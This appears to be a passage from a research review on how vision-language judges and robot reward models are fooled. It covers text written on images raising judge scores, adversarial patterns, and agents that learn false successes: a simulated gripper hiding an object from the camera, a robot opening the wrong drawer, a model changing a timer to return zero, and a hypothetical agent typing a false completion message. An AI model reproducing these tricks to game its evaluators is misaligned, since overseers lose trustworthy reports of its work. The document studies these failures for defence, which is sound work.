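| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.82 | +0.13 | −0.11 |

Writing the instruction on the image raised the average score for every judge in every group, by 3% to 110%. LLaVA-1.5 had the largest percentage increase because its score started low, with its average for animals rising from 0.83 to 1.74. Boxes had a larger effect on GPT-4o, whose average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05, but they lowered the scores of three other judges. The beauty filter changed scores by −8.3% to +3.8%.

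The researchers tried several versions of most edits and reported the most effective one for each judge and group. They tested 16 levels of brightness, so some of the small increases may be due to chance. They also chose the best of five positions for every piece of text, but the text "Reference Image" had the same advantage and barely changed most judges' scores. Choosing the best position therefore doesn't explain the whole effect of the written instruction, and the meaning of the words seems to matter. The researchers drew only one version of the boxes, by hand.

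The team then changed GPT-4.1-mini's prompt in two ways, either warning the judge to disregard superficial changes or telling it to reason step by step before scoring. The written instruction raised scores by 5.8% with the standard prompt, 5.3% with the warning and 6.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The warning, which did not mention text, made the judge stricter about all images. It lowered the average for unedited ones from 1.36 to 1.27, so the gap between edited and unedited images barely changed. With step-by-step reasoning, the boxes raised scores by 4.1% instead of lowering them by 1.0%, possibly because they direct the model's attention to the objects as it reasons.

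Comparing two images instead of scoring one did not solve the problem. The team generated a second set of images from the same instructions and had GPT-4.1-mini choose between paired images from the two sets, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five groups, the first set initially won no more often than the second. After the edits, it won more often in all four.

Hwang and colleagues edited digital files, so their results show how a judge responds to words but not how easily an agent could put words in front of a camera. An image generator can draw the words directly, and one later learned to do this for its judge. A robot would need a suitable printed object within reach.

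### Which attacks carry over, and do better models resist them?

Attacks that use readable text generally need less knowledge of the target model. Ling and colleagues used one open model to choose their text and CLIP to choose its location, yet the text affected all ten models to some degree. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) chose misleading words by their CLIP similarity to the picture, and this method also worked against InstructBLIP. Such attacks can transfer between models without a shared accidental flaw because the models have all learned to read.

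Optimized patterns carry over less reliably. Some of the photographs Liang and colleagues used show people wearing shirts with patches made for older detectors. The shirts had no noticeable effect on the 11 newer models, which found the wearers in 95–100% of the pictures. The patterned ball worked against both Pi0 and RDT, but the team had computed its pattern using both models, so the test doesn't show whether it would work against a third.

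The two kinds of attack can also overlap. Liang and colleagues observed that their patches for detectors consist of fine patterns, while those for vision-language models contain shapes that resemble text. They did not optimize for letters, and a person might not be able to read the shapes.

Evidence on model size is mixed for both kinds. *SCAM* found that a larger vision encoder does not by itself help against misleading labels, but a larger language model does. Ling and colleagues, however, found that the larger Llama model was more vulnerable to instructions in their simulated city, where the attack worked in 72–92% of trials on the 90-billion-parameter version and 44–64% on the 11-billion one. Indoors the two were about equally vulnerable. The difference between the studies may be because a larger language model is better at recognizing that a label and an object disagree, but also better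 at reading and following an instruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the least affected of the ten models, at 16–35%, and the researchers suspect this was because it read text in images poorly.

Model size made no consistent difference to robustness against optimized patterns. The smallest vision-language model that Liang and colleagues tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, was the most robust. Zhao and colleagues found that some smaller models lost more accuracy than larger ones when describing images, but that models of all sizes lost a lot of accuracy when answering questions.

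Some newer models are less affected by written words. The written instruction raised GPT-4.1's average score by 0.10 points, compared with 0.25 for the older GPT-4o, but it raised LLaVA-OneVision's score as much as the older LLaVA-1.5's. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that instructions shown as images still influenced newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral-Large-3, unless the letters were too small to read.

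## Why might training against a visual reward model lead an agent to such scenes?

Writing the instruction on a picture raised the scores given by all eight judges that Hwang and colleagues tested, although the picture matched the instruction no better than before. People made those edits deliberately, but an agent can learn to make the same edit without starting out with that aim, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever raises the score.

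### The attacker's objective and the agent's

An attacker who wants a model to report success looks for the scene *s* with the highest average score over the viewing conditions *t*:

*attacker: s\* = argmax over s of E[ f(R(s,t)) ]*

An agent draws its actions *a* from a policy *π*, and the actions produce a scene *s(a)*. Its training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

*agent: π\* = argmax over π of E[ f(R(s(a),t)) ]*

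The quantity inside the brackets is the same, and sometimes *f* is too. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) taught robots to put books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object. Their reward was the log probability a classifier gave to "success". The search for the 3D-printed turtle's texture used the log probability of "rifle", with a penalty for visible changes.

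Training can also average over views without anyone planning it. If lighting and object positions vary between episodes, a false success that works from only one angle earns little reward on average, so training favours one that works from many. If the camera and lighting are fixed, the scene only has to work from one viewpoint.

There are two important differences. An attacker rules out scenes in which the task really is done. Training does not, so the agent may find that doing the task is the easiest way to score well. The attacker may also have the gradient of *f*, whereas the agent's training algorithm doesn't need it. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of such algorithms, rely on this identity:

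*∇E[f] = E[ f × ∇ log π(a) ]*

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. After each episode, the algorithm computes which change to the weights would make the episode's actions more likely, multiplies that change by the score, and averages over many episodes. The evaluator provides only the score, so training is a black-box search, like the one that learned to place textured squares on ImageNet pictures.

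If the classifier misses a real success, the robot learns more slowly, but if it labels a failure as a success, training moves the policy towards that outcome. This is why Singh and colleagues attribute exploitation of the classifier to false positives.

### Four conditions for discovery

Sharing an objective with an attacker doesn't guarantee that an agent will arrive at an attacker's scene. Four conditions have to hold:

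1. Some scene produces a false success.
2. The agent's actions can produce that scene.
3. The agent does produce it at some point in training.
4. It scores higher than the outcomes it would replace.

The first condition, a flaw in the reward, is easy to meet. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues call a substitute reward unhackable if, roughly, a policy change that raises it can never lower the true reward. They prove that if every possible policy is available, no substitute meets this standard except in trivial cases. The proof covers policies that no agent would follow, so it doesn't show that training will find the flaw. The researchers conclude that engineers must limit either the available policies or the optimization.

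There are also practical reasons to expect errors from a reward model that works from images. A classifier learns what failure looks like from examples, and Singh and colleagues argue that these would prevent exploitation only if they covered every state the robot could reach. A robot can shelve a book wrongly in too many ways to photograph them all. Gleave and colleagues at FAR AI, a research organization, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that they knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

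### What each kind of agent can change

Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker supply any input. Leike and colleagues point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that an agent may not have this freedom, because it has to produce the misleading observations by acting in its environment. An adversarial scene is a case of what they call reward gaming, which exploits a reward model's errors, as opposed to reward tampering, which bypasses or alters the model.

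*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the well-known example of a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes, which interferes with the camera. If the robot pushed the mess under a sofa instead, the camera would still work and the deception would be in the scene.

How much an agent can change depends on what it controls.

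| Agent | What its actions change | False successes within easy reach | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | The position and pose of objects and of the arm itself | An object that only looks held or placed, a gripper blocking the view, a printed label turned towards the camera | A computed pattern of colours |
| Image generator | The whole image | Added words, boxes and textures | Images very unlike those it learned to draw |
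| Computer-use agent | Whatever the software displays | A typed message saying that the job is complete, a view scrolled past the unfinished part | Displays that the software doesn't allow |

An image generator can exploit the widest range of patterns because the reward model scores its output directly, without the printing or photographing that would destroy fine detail. Its false successes are adversarial examples, but not physical ones, because they involve no scene or camera.

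For a computer-use agent, the screen takes the place of the scene, and the screenshot records it accurately. The agent can do little more than type text in a form with fixed fields, but it can display almost any picture with a drawing program or a web browser. It may also be able to tamper with the evaluation, such as by editing the file that holds the result.

A robot arm can make many attempts, but each one changes only a few things. It might have time for as many runs as the search for the patterned ball took, but an ordinary arm can't recolour a ball between runs.

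### How far training shifts the outcomes

Engineers often subtract a penalty from the score to keep a policy from moving too far from its starting point. One reason, according to Gleave and colleagues, is that reward models for text assign high scores to gibberish, and a language model trained without the penalty learns to write it.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose every episode ends in one of a few outcomes. Outcome *i* has score *rᵢ*, its share of episodes is *qᵢ* before training, and its share afterwards is *pᵢ*. Training with the penalty maximizes

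*Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)*

The first sum is the average score, and the second is the KL divergence. The number *β* sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a small *β* means strong optimization.

To find the best shares, consider moving a tiny share from outcome *j* to outcome *i*. For each unit moved, the total changes by

*[rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)] − [rⱼ − β ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)]*

At the optimum no such move helps, so the bracketed expression must have the same value for every outcome. Solving for *pᵢ* gives

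*pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. Each outcome's new share is therefore its initial share multiplied by exp(score/*β*) and then rescaled. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, use this formula to predict which failures a robot will learn, and trace it to papers from 2022 and 2023.

Take a robot that fails plainly in 80% of its first episodes, with a score of 0.1. It really succeeds in 15%, scoring 0.7, and reaches a false success in 5%, scoring 0.8. With *β* at 0.2, the formula gives these weights:

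- plain failure: 0.80 × exp(0.5) = 1.32
- real success: 0.15 × exp(3.5) = 4.97
- false success: 0.05 × exp(4) = 2.73

The weights add up to 9.02, and dividing each by this total gives the shares in the table's third row.

| *β* | Plain failures | Real successes | False successes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 55% | 30% | 0.64 |
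| 0.15 | 6% | 57% | 37% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 52% | 47% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 29% | 71% | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.80 |

At first, real and false successes both rise because they replace plain failures. Real success peaks at about 57%. By then few plain failures remain, and false successes can grow only by replacing real ones. They overtake real successes when *β* falls to about 0.09. The average score keeps rising throughout, so an engineer who watches only the score won't see that anything is wrong. An engineer who stops at *β* = 0.2 and measures real success will find it has more than tripled, but may not notice that false success has risen sixfold.

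A false success can become more common without outscoring a real one. When optimization gets slightly stronger, an outcome's share rises if its score is above the current average, which is the test Luo and colleagues use. The average starts at 0.23 in this example, so if the false success scored 0.6 instead of 0.8, its share would still rise from 5% to 14% at *β* = 0.2. Optimizing more strongly would then reduce its share, to 4% at *β* = 0.05, because real successes would have the top score. With the original score of 0.8, stronger optimization increases its share instead.

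The relevant average also depends on which outcomes a false success can replace. A robot that always grasps one of two cups has no plain failures, so grasping the wrong cup can only replace grasping the right one. If the wrong cup scores 0.6 and the right one 0.7, training would make the wrong grasp less frequent from the start. The fourth condition therefore compares a false success only with the outcomes it would replace.

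Amodei and colleagues suggest capping the reward to guard against rare strategies with extreme scores, but add that a cap would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. The example shows why, because a cap of 0.7 would give real and false successes the same reward, and training would then keep them at their initial ratio of three real to one false. False successes would no longer displace real ones, but they would still grow from 5% of episodes to 25%.

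The formula describes an ideal end point where the policy can trade outcomes freely and the reward model never changes. Luo and colleagues treat it as only a first approximation when training adjusts all of a policy's weights, because such training also creates behaviour the initial policy lacked.

### What an agent never tries

An outcome that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Similarly, training can't strengthen actions that the agent never takes in any episode.

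Whether the agent encounters such a scene during training depends heavily on how often the scene comes up by chance. If it comes up once in 1,000 episodes on average, the probability of the agent meeting it at least once in 5,000 episodes is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. For a scene that comes up once in a million episodes, the probability is about 0.5%.

For very rare outcomes, the formula can badly mispredict a real training run. If the worked example also included a printed pattern that scored 1.0 and had an initial share of one in a million, the formula would give it about 30% of all episodes at *β* = 0.02. But a run of 5,000 episodes would have a 99.5% chance of never including the pattern, in which case it would not affect training.

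The chance of producing a precise pattern at random is lower than one in a million. If a sheet of 100 black or white squares fools the evaluator only when 40 particular squares have the right colour, a random sheet would work about once in 1.1 trillion tries. Even if the robot could print a new sheet for every episode, a run of 5,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 220 million of producing one that works. But a gripper will come between the camera and an object by accident many times in a day.

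These probabilities assume that the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but training changes it. Suppose a false success requires five adjustments, and the agent has a one in 100 chance of making each one in a given episode. It would make all five together in about one episode in 10 billion. But if each adjustment raises the score a little, training can make the first habitual, and the agent can then find the second while still making the first, and so on. Each adjustment then takes about 100 episodes to find, plus the time needed to reinforce it.

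Singh and colleagues note that the logarithm of a classifier's probability often rises smoothly as the robot approaches its goal, which helps it learn the task. This graded score can also lead the robot towards a scene that the classifier mistakes for success, if scenes that almost fool it score better than plain failures. If the reward is only "success" or "failure", the agent has to produce the complete false success by accident, but that accident can be brief if one misleading frame triggers the reward.

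### Does the agent look for errors, or only repeat what worked?

Researchers disagree about how far this process goes. Amodei and colleagues describe a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". The system can become very capable, while the reward function is fixed and can't respond to attempts to game it. They expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and warned that learned reward functions may give abnormally high values for some inputs. They also expected that an agent that found an easy source of reward would be unlikely to stop using it.

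One of their examples is a genetic algorithm, a program that randomly varies a design and keeps the versions that score best. It was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Variation and selection were enough to find the flaw in the test, even though the program had no concept of a radio or of cheating.

Gleave and colleagues separate an agent's ability to exploit an evaluator from its incentive to do so. They rate the incentive as high when the evaluator supplies the training signal, because training then rewards fooling it, and as low when the agent learns by copying demonstrations, because training then rewards only matching them. They describe these ratings as subjective.

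Their experimental evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2022 work they cite, members of the team trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Starting from random play, it could win decisively against an unprotected KataGo after 0.3% of KataGo's training time. So a system can be much better than people at its task and still lose to a crude opponent that learns by trial and error.

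This is strong evidence for the first condition but weaker evidence for the others. The program could make any legal move and play as many games as its computers allowed, while a robot has limited reach and slow trials. The program also had hardly any other way to win, because learning to play Go properly against a player that strong would have taken far longer than finding a weakness. An agent trained against a reward model can usually get reward by doing the task.

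AI researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that people often misunderstand what reward does, and he restates his case in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it but does not automatically make the agent want more reward. He does not expect policy-gradient training to produce an agent that mainly aims to maximize its reward function. His example is an agent that searches, while it is working, for whatever input would most strongly activate its particular reward model, which would give it the same goal as an attacker.

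Turner accepts that current language models often find unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He calls this specification gaming, and says calling it "reward hacking" confuses it with seeking reward for its own sake.

He also criticizes plans to give an AI the goal of getting high scores from a grader. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that an agent that cares only about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce doesn't care about the diamonds themselves, so it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. But he thinks developers can train a useful agent without a flawless grader, because the agent need not adopt the grader's output as its goal.

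Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing a search for reward model errors by the agent from one by the training process. In the worked example, the robot never looks for errors, but false successes still rise from 5% to 30% of episodes because it repeats what scored well. Turner's argument therefore does not rule out training reinforcing a false success that the agent already meets by accident. Gleave and colleagues similarly write that the optimization process will "try" to exploit an evaluator even if the agent does not.

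His argument is stronger for scenes that the agent never encounters. A reward model may give a perfect score to some strange printed pattern, but if no episode contains the pattern, training does not push the agent towards it, and the agent can still learn to do the task. Optimization will therefore not necessarily exploit a weak evaluator. Training strengthens only what the agent has tried, but this limits the agent less than it seems to, because each round changes what the agent tries next. The radio circuit presumably arose this way, through many small variations.

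If the agent only repeats what worked, its false successes should grow out of things it already did early in training, and an engineer could find many of them by watching the untrained policy. Luo and colleagues base their proposed check on this. If the trained agent instead looks for ways to satisfy the evaluator, it could produce scenes that did not appear in the early episodes.

### An agent that can reason about its evaluator

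Turner's original argument suits a robot that starts out knowing nothing. Early in training, such a robot has no concept of reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In his later post, Turner explains that he no longer relies on this argument for language models, because they have been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that an agent will seek reward directly, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such an agent by itself.

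*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a policy uses knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how someone will judge its work. This changes the third condition, because the agent no longer has to find a false success by accident. A computer-use agent that works out that a model will judge its last screenshot could type a false confirmation on its first attempt. If reasoning raised the chance of that false success from one in a million episodes to one in 100, a run of 5,000 episodes would contain about 50 examples for training to reinforce.

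Reasoning helps an agent find some kinds of scene more than others. An agent can think of a misleading label, a look-alike or a hidden mess, much as the Marines thought of the cardboard box without seeing any scores. But it can't produce a computed adversarial pattern by reasoning alone. A computer-use agent that can run programs might obtain a model similar to the reward model and compute a pattern against that, but such patterns often fail to work on a different model.

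There is little evidence about agents' goals. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports his prediction about tampering, but an agent that leaves the reward code alone may still arrange a misleading scene. Turner notes that there are no experimental data on agents that act for the sake of reward without tampering. An agent's written reasoning is not conclusive either, since "to get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well".

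One reader replied to Turner's post that models such as OpenAI's o3 sometimes do strange new things that training never rewarded, as long as these seem to count as solving the task. This is only an impression, but if it is right, an agent could go beyond repeating what worked even if its goal were only to make the task pass the check, not to get reward. Another reader mentioned a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead changed the timer to return zero. A third reader compared the timer to a camera, which would mean that the model tampered with the instrument and left the scene unchanged.

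How much a reasoning agent can exploit also depends on how many tries it gets. Gleave and colleagues think a model used only for a final check would be hard to fool, because the agent may not know what the check involves and can't learn from failed attempts. But they doubt a laboratory would discard an expensive system after one bad result. It would more likely adjust the training and test again, giving the system another chance. Their Go research shows how much a few tries can help. The program trained against KataGo won only about 3% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program that it had never played before. A human on the team who understood the strategy adapted it after a few games and then beat Leela Zero frequently.

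## Have robots learned to fool the reward models that watch them?

At least one simulated robot has done so. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the gripper only appeared to be holding it.

People compared two short clips of the robot at a time and chose the one they thought came closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to their choices, trained the robot on that function, and then showed people more pairs for which its predictions were least certain. If people preferred clips in which the gripper covered the object, the fitted function would score such views highly. The reward model could therefore have matched people's judgements and still been wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, attributes it to a failure of human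 perception and notes that people saw the robot from only one angle.

From the camera's angle, a gripper in front of the object looked much like a gripper around it, so a reward model that predicted the evaluators' judgments more accurately would not have helped. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. It didn't report in its post how often the robot used the trick or how much training the robot took to learn it.

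### Classifiers that decide when a task is done

Having a person judge every outcome takes too long, so engineers often train a success classifier, which takes a camera image and outputs the probability that the task is done. In the simplest version, they train it on pictures of finished and unfinished tasks. The robot then trains on the classifier's score, and the classifier stays fixed even when the robot reaches states unlike any in the pictures.

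Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method called VICE that keeps retraining the classifier on the robot's own attempts. A person supplies examples of success only. The method then works like this:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the program records every state it visits.
2. The program retrains the classifier to distinguish the success examples from the recorded states, and labels all the recorded states as failures.
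3. The training algorithm updates the policy to score better with the new classifier.
4. The cycle repeats.

Labelling every state the robot visits as a failure can work even if the robot sometimes succeeds, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a state makes up a share *a* of the success examples and a share *b* of the robot's states, and the classifier trains on equal numbers of each. The best possible classifier then gives that state a score of *a/(a + b)*. A false success that fills 30% of the robot's states but appears in none of the examples scores 0. A real success that makes up 10% of the examples scores 99% when it makes up 0.1% of the robot's states, and still scores 50% when it makes up 10%.

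To account for this fall in the score of real successes, VICE gives the classifier a particular form:

*D = p / (p + π)*

Here *p* is a learned measure of how well a state and action match the success examples, and *π* is the policy's probability of taking that action. The reward, *log D − log(1 − D)*, simplifies to *log p − log π*. The first term favours states that resemble success, and the second keeps the policy exploring by favouring actions it rarely takes.

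Fu and colleagues tested VICE in simulation against a fixed classifier, which they had trained on success states and on states reached by a random policy. In one task, an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. On average, the cylinder ended 0.25 units from the target with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. But it ended 0.17 units away when the arm was trained with a correct reward, given only when the cylinder was in the target area. A correct reward can also train a robot poorly if it is rarely given, so we can't tell from these distances whether the arm fooled the fixed classifier or merely got too little guidance from it.

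VICE cannot correct for a failure that looks identical to success, such as when the gripper hides the object, because the same image then belongs in both the success examples and the negative examples.

### Asking about the most convincing states

VICE needed many examples of success, 10,000 of them for the cylinder task. Singh and colleagues reduced the number by having a person label a few of the robot's states during training:

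1. The program trains a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures.
2. The robot practises, with the log of the classifier's success probability as its reward.
3. At fixed intervals, the program looks through all the states since the last question and picks the one with the highest success probability.
4. A person looks at that picture and answers whether the task is done.
5. The program adds the answer to the training set, retrains the classifier and lets the robot continue.

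The team found that a common alternative, asking about the pictures where the classifier is least certain, worked poorly. The aim is to remove false successes, which are by definition states that the classifier rates highly. Training also moves the robot towards such states, so the highest-scoring picture is the best place to look for a problem.

The full method combines these questions with VICE. All the robot's states count as failures, and the program adds a picture to the success examples if the person confirms it. The team tested four versions, two of which use the questions, on a real robot arm, starting with 80 pictures of success per task. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

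| Task | Training time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | About 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | About 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | About 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled less than half a percent of the robot's time steps. The combination worked in all ten trials of each task, but that is too few to rule out occasional failures.

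The zeros for the fixed classifier fit the team's explanation that the robot exploited it, but a robot that learned nothing would also have scored zero. The paper does not rule this out, because it neither describes any states that fooled the classifier nor compares the classifier's scores with real success during training.

### What robot training uses now

Fixed classifiers are still common. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, offers both a fixed classifier and VICE. Its successor, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains a classifier for each task beforehand on about 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of failure. Collecting them takes about five minutes, and the operators add more examples if the classifier makes mistakes. *HACTS* (2025) uses similar numbers of pictures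 to teach a robot to close a rubbish bin.

These classifiers usually exceed 95% accuracy on test pictures, but that figure can mislead. If the test pictures had the same mix as the training pictures, a classifier that always answered "failure" would score 83%. The *HACTS* program also queries its classifier at every step, so even a low error rate can lead to false rewards. If the classifier wrongly reports success in 1% of failed frames, and these errors are independent, an episode of 100 such frames has a 63% chance of at least one false reward.

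Human supervision is probably part of why such systems work anyway. Operators give the robot 20 to 30 demonstrations and take over when it gets stuck, so it reaches real successes early and does not depend on the classifier to find them. Several cameras, some on the robot's wrist, also make failures harder to hide.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) confirm in *EvoHIL* that engineers usually train the classifier before learning begins and then leave it fixed. Their system retrains it while the robot practises. The robot gets a reward only if a person confirms success or the classifier's score stays high for several consecutive frames. The system labels every unconfirmed frame as a provisional example of failure, even if the classifier had just rewarded it, so a confident mistake can't become a new example of success.

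Zhang and colleagues designed this rule for changes in lighting, not for robots that exploit their reward. It should still lower the score of a false success that a robot keeps producing, if the person watching is not fooled too. It also mislabels real successes that the person is slow to confirm.

### A prompted model that rewards too early

A general vision-language model, prompted to judge whether a video shows the task completed, can replace the classifier. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task using such a model's output as the only reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never actually completed the task.

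This happened because the model often reported success too early. In pick-and-place tasks, it sometimes classified picking up the object as success. The robot has to grip a nut before it can finish the assembly, so it is likely to reach this false success first. Once lifting the nut earns the full reward, the robot gains nothing by placing it.

The team's repair, Demo2Reward, changes the wording of the instruction and leaves the model alone. It starts from a few successful demonstrations, between 3 and 10 in most cases, and cuts each one into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments. Most of these clips stop before the task is done, so they serve as examples of failure. A second vision-language model looks at the mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it scores better on

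*correct rejections + 0.01 × correct acceptances*

where both terms are rates between 0 and 1. After 100 rounds, the wording stays fixed for the robot's training.

The formula puts almost all its weight on avoiding false successes, so an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered from such an instruction, so they ran it several times with different models and kept the best result. They report that robots learned better with the new wording in several simulated tasks, and that a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot.

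All the failure examples in this method come from demonstrations that were going well. A clip may show a lid that has not yet reached the pot, but it will not show the arm placing the lid on a different pot or blocking the camera. The new wording may therefore keep the reward model from declaring success too early without protecting against other false successes.

### Reward models built for robots

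*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robots, describes RoboReward and Robometer, two vision-language models released in 2026 and trained specifically to score robot videos. It reports that RoboReward's developers tested leading general models as rewards and found serious errors on tasks that people judge easily. In one case, a model called a failed attempt to open a drawer a success. RoboReward's training set has about 45,000 robot runs, and its test set has about 2,800 that people verified.

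Robometer's makers trained it on more than a million runs. According to Luo and colleagues, they then showed that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that performed the right action on the wrong object, and that these false successes reinforced the wrong behaviour during training.

Luo and colleagues found the same fault in Robometer. Their October 2026 preprint, *CRITICHACK*, is the most detailed evidence on this question because it measures what robots actually did while training on a visual reward.

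### The wrong drawer

In the study's main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot fails but opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further, the run counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator tracks the position of every drawer, so Luo and colleagues could label each run without using a model to judge it.

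The robot's diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a short sequence of movements remains. The team first trained this policy without any learned reward, then fine-tuned it over 5,040 practice episodes. Robometer took eight frames from each episode as input and output the probability that the task was done at the end. RoboReward rated the same frames from 1 to 5. As a control, the team trained identical policies on a ground-truth reward, which measured how far the middle drawer had opened.

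Before fine-tuning, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of runs and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, based on 512 test runs per policy.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
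| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

When trained with a learned reward, the robot got better at the task but also opened the wrong drawer far more often. With the ground-truth reward, the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero. Since everything else was the same, the learned reward must have caused the difference. The result held when the team repeated the Robometer and ground-truth training three more times each.

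The published recipe, which follows Robometer's instructions for training robots, rewards estimated progress and ends an episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer runs, this success test accepted 89% of failures involving the wrong object but only 73% of real successes.

A second set of drawer experiments shows that most of the new wrong-object failures had been plain failures before training. The team tested the starting policy and five Robometer-trained versions of it on the same 512 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run. Across the 2,560 before-and-after comparisons, 302 plain failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Changes between successes and wrong-object failures nearly cancelled out, with 45 successes becoming wrong-object failures and 50 going the other way. This suggests that the robot had learned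 to open drawers but still could not reliably choose the right one.

The policies for this second set had already trained on RoboReward and Robometer, which could have influenced the results. But the main experiments started with a policy that had never trained on a learned reward, and they showed the same pattern.

The behaviour carried over to a real robot arm. The team ran the main policies from simulation on the arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 10 trials (8.3%) before fine-tuning to 29 (24.2%) after training on Robometer. Successes rose only from 13 to 21, so the trained robot opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. After ground-truth training, it succeeded in 24 trials and made a wrong-object failure in 12. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is uncertain, with a 95% interval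 from about 4 to 25 points.

### How a good accuracy figure hid the fault

Robometer passed the two checks an engineer would normally make before trusting a reward model. It separated successes from failures, and the robot improved when it trained on the reward.

The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the main policy's runs before fine-tuning. It was 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

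The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each one is. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object and 352 were plain failures, against which the AUROC was .914:

*(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850*

Plain failures are easy to recognize because little has moved. They made up 83% of the failures, so they dominated the average and hid the fact that Robometer could barely distinguish which drawer had opened. In the second set of experiments, the overall AUROC was .813, but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was .372, which means Robometer usually scored opening the wrong drawer higher than opening the right one. Of the 16 highest-scoring runs, 13 were wrong-object failures.

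Robometer seems to fail because its score depends much more on the kind of task than on the object named. When the team changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher. A person looking at the same frames could see which drawer had moved, since nothing blocked the camera's view as the gripper had when it was in front of the object.

### Predicting the fault before training

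The KL-regularized formula predicts that an outcome will become more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs no training:

1. Run the untrained policy, meaning the one that fine-tuning will start from, a few hundred times.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
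4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average of the runs they can replace.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other run, so it is compared with the average over all runs. The choice of comparison matters in the stacking task, where the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, either blue or nearly the same red, serves as a decoy. The untrained robot chooses a cube by position, not colour, so stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target.

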